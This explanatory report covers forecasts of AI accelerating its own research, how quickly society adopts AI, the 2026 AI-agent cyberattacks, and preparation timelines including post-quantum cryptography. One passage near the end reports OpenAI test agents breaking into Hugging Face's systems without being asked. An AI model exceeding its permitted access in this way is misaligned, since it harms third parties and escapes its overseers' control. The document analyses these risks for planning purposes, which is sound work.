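In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to try to measure how easily labour can substitute for compute. Their two models gave conflicting results. Labour and compute substitute for each other fairly easily in the first, but labour is of little use without more compute in the second, which accounts for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe these findings as inconclusive.

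The two models conflict because it is unclear how much computation a useful experiment requires. If it requires a fixed amount, better software lets the same chips run more experiments every year. If it must be a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier training run, the same chips run fewer experiments as models grow. A company could find out which is true by giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but from people who make this trade-off every week.

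Compute matters for using ideas as well as for testing them. Much of the measured progress in AI software has come from methods that help large models more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, a better method adds nothing until a company has enough compute to exploit it. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would then eventually stop improving too, however good the methods became. The same paper also offers an explanation that leaves more room for acceleration. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected ever more compute, and could find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

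AI may also speed up only some parts of model building. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one. Even if that step no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, a real acceleration that fades once the improved part is no longer the bottleneck. They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network.

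Training time also limits how fast the loop can run. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that Chan and his co-authors acknowledge that training a large model takes three months or more. A company couldn't train such a model and learn from it within five weeks, so a year's progress in that time would have to come from shorter runs or from improving existing models.

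METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic and, according to the Indian Express, saw no evidence of significant ones that would prevent further progress, though its analysis is redacted. Even if the finding is correct, it is better evidence about the next few months than about a tenfold acceleration. In the first row of the table, a company that multiplied its researchers by ten would see output rise by 80 percent and might reasonably conclude that it faced no significant bottleneck. Multiplying them by another hundred would add only about 10 percent more.

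In practice, compute is growing too. The world's stock of AI chips has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. If labour became unlimited at an elasticity of 0.5, research output would grow in proportion to compute. That would not be an explosion, though it would still be fast by the standards of other industries.

### Is today's loop strong enough?

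The growth model describes a future in which AI supplies all the research effort. People still supply much of it today, so the next year or two depends on how much each improvement in AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would keep speeding up even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from more efficient software.

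They put the return at 1, as described above, and estimate the effect of software on capability at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index relate to compute. The effect of capability on research productivity must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

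The paper estimates the actual figure by comparing two moments. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. That is well short of 15 percent, even though the paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. It concludes that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

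Their conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. If you replace their value of 1 with 1.9, the top of the range that 董 reports from Chan and colleagues, the threshold drops from 15 percent to about 8 percent, and the 9 percent estimate exceeds it. The conclusion changes at a return of about 1.8. So the two September papers can give opposite answers about the present, mainly because of one poorly measured ratio.

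Both papers predate METR's 5 November report. Newer staff polls at Anthropic allow a repeat of the rough calculation. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model. If that took about four months, and Anthropic's own index rose at 27 points a year, reported productivity rose about 8 percent per point, much the same as before. The polls are informal and the index is slightly different, so the result is not conclusive, but it gives no sign that the loop has crossed the higher threshold.

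This is consistent with METR's finding that progress has roughly doubled in speed, because a company can progress twice as fast while relying on a growing supply of chips and staff. But the calculation casts doubt on whether the speedup would keep increasing without that growth. The most alarming forecasts depend on such an increase if chips become scarce.

The loop could also accelerate without bringing AGI much closer. It needs only the abilities used to improve AI software, and these may advance faster than others because a computer can check much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they say the distinction might not last, because a system that excelled at narrow optimisation might discover, for example, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

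### Forecasts before METR's report

Even before METR's report, some researchers expected AI to take over much of AI research soon. Exame reports that Chan and colleagues cite projections in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. They think AI is on course to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They say the explosion has not begun, although the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio*, they call the evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and do not present the explosion as inevitable.

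Jack Clark, one of the paper's authors, had personally estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance an AI system could autonomously build its successor by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with a pilot study that METR published in August 2025. The median expert in that study gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 8 percent.

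Anthropic made an even earlier forecast, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction and says it should ideally have been more precise, but argues that it is unlikely to come true. Anthropic raises money on the promise of powerful AI, so it benefits when people believe the technology is close. That doesn't make the prediction wrong, and METR's findings have made it seem less strange.

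### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project is the best-known group to have revised its forecast because of METR's report. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group later moved its forecasts to later dates, then began moving them earlier again in 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group uses this term for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

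Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in their summer update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also introduced a method based on how much AI speeds up engineers. They take the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1, estimate how quickly it doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

The November update was a much larger change. The group defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI so good that a company would rather have it alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was around 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect it in 2027, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance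 that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a milestone closer to AGI, will arrive before 2028.

They calculated that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

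- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's measure of how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027.
- Extending the growing research benefit of each index point gives July or December 2027.
- Davidson's simple model gives superintelligence within about a year, on the assumption that software improvements alone can sustain the loop.

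The straight-line method assumes no further acceleration, so it does not need the feedback loop to get stronger. Most of the change in the forecast therefore comes from accepting that progress is already much faster than it was. As a result, the forecast depends less on arguments about the return to research and more on the accuracy of METR's estimate. The forecast also relies on research taste, the quality that is hardest to measure.

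The group's full model does include the loop. To account for METR's findings, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later, because many of the fastest futures had accelerated even more sharply. This procedure keeps the model's structure, even though the present was very unlikely under that model. Such a low probability may mean the structure is wrong, in which case the remaining futures are poor guides. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had failed but could not reach strong conclusions.

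The agreement between the five methods is also weaker support than it seems, because they depend largely on the same company and overlapping evidence. If Anthropic's scores overstate its progress, or its staff overstate their productivity, several methods will be wrong in the same direction. The authors say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

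### Other reactions

Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks the group has gone too far. On thezvi, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under", and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He needed to revise his views less than others did because he already believed what AI companies said about their internal progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

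Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety field still expect extreme risks, such as a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, to be a few years away. It quotes Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" of such a disaster within six months, and calls this an outlier. METR's Ajeya Cotra said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The article also notes that the field is small, and Cotra and Christiano are married, so their warnings are probably less independent than those of two strangers.

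Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, thinks forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong trend. Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person would need) that an AI completes at a given success rate. In influential versions of the trend, by next year AI will complete tasks that would take a person years. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares these projections with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work, where instructions are vague and no program can grade the result. The length of real-world tasks that AI completed at an 80 percent success rate in OpenAI's data also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or extensions of METR's trend predicted.

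This is a good reason to doubt that benchmark trends will lead directly to a superhuman AI researcher, since research involves many messy tasks. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures. AI can also speed up a laboratory a great deal while people handle the parts it does badly, and four months is a short period to judge a trend from. The comparison would be more informative if Anthropic published the same measure, particularly for its unreleased models.

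This evidence makes a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a serious possibility, but expecting one then means trusting redacted findings and extrapolations that share their weaknesses. The date of AGI is even less certain. Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all digital work, because companies would use it to build better systems. But if the acceleration stays narrow, as Cunningham and colleagues think it might at first, AI could surpass people at AI research years before it can do nearly all other intellectual work.

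## Does faster progress in the laboratory reach society faster?

Faster AI research leaves society less time only if the results spread soon after laboratories produce them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think most of the effects will arrive slowly. Although they call AI a "normal technology", they put its importance on the scale of the industrial revolution. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

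### Four stages at four speeds

*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) is an edited transcript of Narayanan's July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. It divides the path from a new AI capability to its social impact into four stages, using software engineering as the example.

1. **Methods.** Models gain new abilities, which is now happening rapidly.
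2. **Products.** Developers turn those abilities into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
3. **Early adoption.** Users learn what the product is good for. Programmers first tried "vibe coding", where they describe what they want and let the AI write it, then found they needed more careful methods for software that customers rely on.
4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, jobs and laws change to suit the technology.

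Narayanan says the fourth stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software. He speculates that companies might one day have AI write programs for each team, which might leave little need for software companies. That would change who employs programmers and what they do, and such changes take far longer than installing a tool.

His main historical example is the factory. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The benefits came when they realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and so arrange the machines around an assembly line. This took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

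Tests of AI models measure only the first stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same argument, Narayanan warns that there is a big gap between models and products, and that evaluating a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace is therefore about methods.

If the fourth stage is slow enough, speeding up the first makes little difference to the total time. Suppose a capability is six years away at the old pace and workplaces then need 20 years to reorganise around it. Doubling the pace of research would cut the total from 26 years to 23, or by 12 percent.

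### What Narayanan concedes

Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", which recursive self-improvement could cause. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, though he is "not particularly losing sleep over it". He denies that AI companies could reach any milestone in the laboratory that would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects AI to amplify what people can do, and ended the talk with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence".

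He spoke four months before METR published its report on Anthropic. The report does not refute him, because his denial is about what happens after researchers develop a capability, however quickly they develop it.

The comparison with electricity is weaker. Factory owners had to work out the new layout themselves, whereas AGI, by definition, could do nearly all the intellectual work of redesigning a company, including writing its software and planning how to retrain its staff. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from the old ones. Some things, such as building machines and passing laws, would still take time, but adaptation could take much less than 40 years.

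The original essay offers little help with this case. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude "superintelligent" AI, an idea they "view as incoherent as usually conceptualized", from their account of how people and AI will divide work. Their framework is therefore a better guide to the years before AGI than after it.

### Effects that come early

Even before AGI, AI may affect some work before organisations adapt to it. Daily Maverick cites a Stanford study of US payrolls that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. In France, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 has fallen 28 percent since late 2022 in the most exposed occupations, compared with 8 percent in the least exposed. The studies can't establish how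 much of this AI caused, and widespread unemployment has not appeared. But an employer can stop hiring juniors without reorganising anything, so this kind of change could come early.

Chatbots also reached the public without institutions having to change first. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges, in a companion guide to the essay, that AI companions and the "AI psychosis" associated with chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers. The manipulation of elections by AI, which many people had thought imminent, has not materialised. Slow adoption helps a government less if it doesn't know which problem to prepare for.

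### The intrusions of autumn 2026

Criminals can do harm with AI long before most firms have reorganised around it. On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's Federal Office for Cybersecurity (BACS) announced the first confirmed attacks with AI agents on organisations in the country. BACS's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten* explains that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", in which an AI agent searches for weaknesses, chooses its tools, evaluates the results, and plans and carries out the next step. Security specialists use the same software to test their own defences.

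The agents exploit default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws. They often take a fraction of the time a person would, and if a defence stops them, they can try another known method. BACS says the number of these agents reachable over the internet had nearly doubled since October, though some may belong to defenders.

Reports disagree on how many of the Swiss attacks succeeded. BACS first said all the attacks it knew of had compromised the victim's systems. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, spoke of five confirmed cases. Blick's *Cyberattacken mit KI* reports that the attackers got in four times. Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten* reports that three of the five attacks were on critical infrastructure and that two of those succeeded, without causing major outages. By 2 December the count had risen to ten institutions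 in four sectors, but with only three successes, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026). Either the later count leaves out some earlier cases or BACS reclassified them, so a success rate calculated from these figures would be unreliable.

Six of the ten attacks were on cantonal authorities, and one of those succeeded. The attackers also got into an IT service provider and an educational institution, but failed at two financial companies. The University of Lugano disclosed that attackers had taken data on about 8,000 users in mid-November. Its operations director told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and exploited a flaw in software for building forms. The logs showed that the attacker had opened all the files at once, which suggested automation, though an ordinary script could do that too.

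BACS's *Hot topics* (2026) records 200 mandatory reports of attacks on Swiss critical infrastructure in the first half of the year, or about 33 a month. Ten AI-assisted cases within a few weeks would be a noticeable share of these, but far from most of them. Schütz does not expect an "apocalypse", though he says the attacks are getting faster and more intense.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued its own warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on the same day as BACS. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, but that attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper because attackers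 could run the tools on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that some of the incidents took services offline or breached systems.

The NCSC thinks standard good practice would prevent nearly all of what it has seen. The frameworks are also easy to detect for now because they are noisy. In the year to the end of August, just before the rise began, the agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Next year's figures should show how large the rise was.

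Other governments have reported similar incidents. dpa-AFX's *Kanada meldet mutmaßlich KI-gestützte Cyberangriffe* (2026) describes unauthorised activity in Canadian government networks, apparently by attackers using AI tools, including an attack on a portal for import and export permits. CBC reported that 125,000 files were stolen from a military recruitment site, but the government had not confirmed this. Martin also notes that Artex, the framework the NCSC was seeing most often, was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission.

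### What the attacks say about the lag

Narayanan's stages describe part of this well, since it took a product, the attack framework, to make existing models' abilities useful to criminals. But the attackers then moved quickly, because they had no workforce to retrain and no regulator to satisfy. Their victims move at the speed he describes, and the slowness that delays AI's effects on the workplace also leaves flaws in their systems unfixed. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames "years of technical debt", meaning old systems that organisations have put off fixing, and a failure to put basic protections in place. BACS now tells companies to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours.

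The pace of research matters much more when the lag is short. Suppose a new hacking capability is six years away at the old pace and reaches criminals six months after it first exists. Doubling the pace of research would shorten the time until attacks begin by 46 percent, from 6.5 years to 3.5, compared with 12 percent for the reorganised workplace.

The autumn attacks needed only cheap models and old flaws, so they are not evidence that the recent acceleration at Anthropic has already reached criminals. They also fit an earlier NCSC forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, since exploiting a known flaw is not an advanced attack. The agency has since extended its concern to the most capable models, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026) that their progress changes the risk for all organisations.

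Misuse of biology would also take only a few people, and the lag does not depend on how many firms use AI. It is probably longer than in hacking, because a model might give advice, but someone would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Defence may be slower too, because a software company can sometimes issue a fix within a day, while a new vaccine needs trials and factories.

### Models nobody outside has used

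A model can also do harm before its developer releases it, during the weeks to months of internal use that Fist and Khan describe. If a company is three months ahead of its own public releases and has doubled its pace, its lead would have taken six months to build at the old rate. Its leaders, or an employee or intruder with access, could use that lead against people who don't know the model exists. The model might also cause damage that nobody asked for, as in July, when agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Daily Maverick cautions against reading too much into that case, because the test was unusual and had reduced safeguards.

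AI speeds up AI research when AI companies use it internally, so this feedback loop can continue even while the rest of the economy is slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption restrains the loop only indirectly, by limiting funding. If customers took years to find profitable uses for AI, the companies would have less revenue to spend on chips, and investors might become less willing to support them.

### Which preparations gain time

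Slow adoption helps most with preparations that become urgent only as more organisations use AI. Legislators can revise employment law, taxes and training while firms work out how to use the technology, and regulators can study the first hospitals or schools to adopt it before writing rules for the rest. The figures on young workers suggest that people entering the job market may need help sooner.

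Slow adoption gives society almost no extra time to secure exposed computer systems, prepare for biological attacks or protect powerful models from theft. Those deadlines depend on when a capability exists and how soon a few people can obtain it. Oversight of internal use has the earliest deadline, because it has to be in place before a company's staff start using the model, which may be months before anyone outside hears of it.

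## How long does preparation take?

A firm can install a software fix in a day, but the United States expects to spend 19 years choosing new encryption methods and installing them across its federal systems. Most other kinds of preparation take between a day and 19 years, and some have no end date. Society can therefore be ready for some dangers years before they arrive, but not ready for others until years afterward.

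### From a day to two decades

| Preparation | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known software flaw | Swiss advice for internet-facing systems | 24 hours |
| Supporting people who lose work | US pandemic relief law, 2020 | 2 weeks from the declaration of a national emergency |
| Narrow international agreement | US–Soviet hotline | 8 months from the Cuban missile crisis |
| Defence against a new disease | First widely tested Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months from genetic sequence to authorisation |
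| Regulation of AI | EU AI Act | 5 years 3 months from proposal to enforcement on general-purpose models |
| Broad international agreement | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 14 and a half years from first scientific warning to entry into force |
| Replacing encryption | US federal systems | 19 years, as planned |
| Making AI reliable | Image classifiers that tiny changes cannot fool | 13 years so far |

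The short times are mostly for things people already knew how to do. Congress could pass pandemic relief in two weeks because governments know how to send people money. Retraining someone as a nurse takes years, even if a legislature funds it quickly. Keep The Future Human argues that AGI would disrupt work "on a timescale far too short for society to adjust", but doesn't estimate how long adjustment would take. The time needed depends on whether displaced workers mainly need income, which can arrive within weeks, or new occupations.

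Another reason the vaccine was developed quickly is that scientists had studied related viruses for years. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, wants to cut development time to 100 days, not counting mass production. Governments can stockpile masks and install air filters before anyone knows which disease to expect, so those defences depend more on funding than on new discoveries.

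A thief who copies a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, has the model. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, described five levels of security for weights and concluded that the highest, meant to withstand the most capable states, would need further research and help from governments. Protecting weights is also partly a hardware problem. A company can tighten its access rules within weeks, but it can't add new security features to chips it has already bought.

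The time needed for safety research is the hardest to estimate. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture, and researchers still have no complete defence. *Keep The Future Human* claims that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make an AI reliably value what people care about. More time would help, but if that claim is right, any estimate of how much researchers need is little more than a guess.

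### Decisions without a schedule

Preparation also involves questions that no institution has begun to settle. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that would force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Besides those already mentioned, their examples include a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, AI that distorts how society works out what is true, and the question of what rights digital beings should have.

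Future AI might help with many of these, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons for not putting them all off until it arrives. Some challenges will arrive before any AI is capable and trustworthy enough to solve them, and some solutions work only in advance. For example, companies and countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

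MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to outpace institutions because people cannot think, talk or learn ten times faster, legislatures and elections follow fixed calendars, and societies usually learn by trying something and correcting it over years. If a century of technological change took a decade, a president in Kennedy's position during the Cuban missile crisis would have 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. They accept that AI advisers could improve decisions, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks.

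Some institutions can speed up in an emergency, as the two-week relief law shows. But a legislature moves that fast by dropping almost everything else, which it cannot do for ten emergencies at once. An emergency session also works best when members broadly agree on the aim. It would be a poor way to decide whether an AI can have rights, because most voters and legislators have barely considered the question.

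### Seven years for one law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task), so legislators added them during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026.

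The rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, will take longer. They were due in August 2026, with another year for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The main duties now begin in December 2027 and those for products in August 2028, more than seven years after the law was first proposed. According to the National Law Review, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, eight months after the Commission proposed the delay and less than a week before the original deadline.

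If AI progress doubles in speed, the five and a quarter years between proposal and enforcement would bring as much progress as ten and a half years at the old pace. A law that regulates a particular technique could be obsolete before anyone enforces it. A law that sets general duties, such as testing models and reporting accidents, would stay relevant longer, but someone would still have to write standards that define those duties precisely.

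New York moved faster with a narrower law. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year and a half after passage. The act requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It leaves out most of what made the European law slow, such as detailed rules for hospitals, employers and the police. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Separate state laws can each take less time than one comprehensive law, but developers may then have to plan for several sets of duties and dates.

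### Nine days to find the source

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives a rough measure of how quickly people can respond when an AI system does something nobody intended. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

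These dates come largely from the companies involved. METR published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. Britain's NCSC responded sooner. Its list of announcements includes a 5 August statement about incidents resulting from tests of frontier AI.

Nine days is short compared with the time legislation takes, but the agents had stopped a week before OpenAI identified them. The attack was over before an outside authority could have traced it and ordered OpenAI to intervene. Only controls already running, such as a secure test environment or an automatic shutdown, could have limited the damage. Faster AI progress hardly affects a nine-day delay directly, but it may let an agent do more in that time.

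A portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, was breached in June 2026, but the government received notice only in September, between two and four months later. A reporting rule like New York's would shorten only part of such a delay, because its 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred and don't include the time it takes to notice. The rule would also apply only if the breach counted as an incident under the law.

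### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key and check who signed a piece of software. Common methods such as RSA rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography relies on problems that should be too hard for either kind of computer. Governments had planned to move to it gradually, mainly because of quantum computers, when AI became another reason to hurry.

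The switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, was already planned to take years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started choosing new methods in 2016 and released the first three standards in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order to speed up their adoption. The order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires federal agencies to use the new methods in high-value and high-impact systems to establish keys by the end of 2030 and to sign data by the end of 2031.

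The order covers only the most important systems, and it excludes national security systems, which have their own rules. A June memo from the White House budget office calls for agencies to move the remaining systems by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Press reports sometimes describe these deadlines too broadly. For example, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) says the order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030.

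On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions), based on work by an unreleased Claude model. Two of the new standards, ML-KEM for keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on lattice problems being hard to solve. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that would solve some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes it is far slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. According to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic said this result lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice both standards use, while the other three papers raised its confidence in less structured lattices.

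Anthropic had shown drafts to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. The panel agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. One member, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky, told ITPro in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1000 quantum operations (the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms) would not be enough.

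Two days later, three US agencies issued a more worrying but less specific statement. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They did not name the systems, and they said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

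It is unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA referred to companies in the plural and did not change its advice on the lattice standards. Telling everyone to adopt those standards faster would be odd if the main concern were a weakness in them. The undisclosed discoveries may therefore concern older methods, though the agencies have not confirmed this. The NSA also tells operators to remove several methods that it does not approve for government use, but it does not claim that anyone has broken them. It suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

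Rumours followed that someone had broken RSA. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, but still advise businesses to move quickly. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, also told readers to upgrade, but postponed a full analysis until the situation was clearer. After assessing Anthropic's results, NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It asked organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition and said cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections.

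The public evidence shows an early warning, but no practical attack before the migration. The warning still came uncomfortably early in the migration. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out NIST's final approach only six weeks before. The June order gave NIST 180 days to begin a trial migration of some of its own systems, and that period had not run out when the agencies issued their warning. NIST has until the end of 2027 to finish the trial.

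Officials can publish an urgent warning within days, but replacing equipment takes longer. Many applications and devices come with their own encryption, so organisations have to find and update each one. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the NSA's instructions, which include planning to replace hardware where necessary. Some devices check their basic software with a component that nobody can update after purchase. From 1 January 2027, new national security equipment must use quantum-resistant methods, but this rule won't fix equipment already in service.

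For some secrets the deadline has already passed. Spies can copy encrypted data now and read it when they acquire a way to break the encryption, and the NSA says adversaries are doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The cryptographer Michele Mosca summarised the problem in an inequality. Let *S* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *M* the years that migration takes, and *Z* the years until somebody can break the old encryption. Some information will leak too early if

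S + M > Z.

Suppose medical records must stay secret for 20 years and a hospital needs four years to switch to new encryption. The last records it sends under the old system are safe only if nobody can break that system for the next 24 years. If AI research meant the old system would be broken in 15 years instead of 30, the hospital would be nine years short instead of having six years to spare. Even if it switched immediately, records it had sent recently would still be at risk, because the old system would be broken before their 20 years were up.

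The British timetable has a similar problem. The NCSC wants organisations to set goals and make an initial plan by 2028, complete the most urgent work by 2031 and finish by 2035. Anthropic's research did not lead it to change these dates. Yet on 4 November it had warned that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Most such attacks would probably exploit ordinary security flaws, so the warning doesn't directly conflict with the timetable. But an organisation that had only reached the planning stage would be short of time if encryption failed too.

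The case also shows the value of starting before a danger is certain. Because NIST began in 2016, defenders in December 2026 already had finished standards to adopt. If AI research found a serious weakness in lattices, they might have to migrate again, and the last search for standards took eight years. This is why there is interest in "crypto-agility", the ability to replace an encryption method without rebuilding the system around it. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* warns that cryptography is "developing more quickly than we are used to".

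### The adaptation buffer

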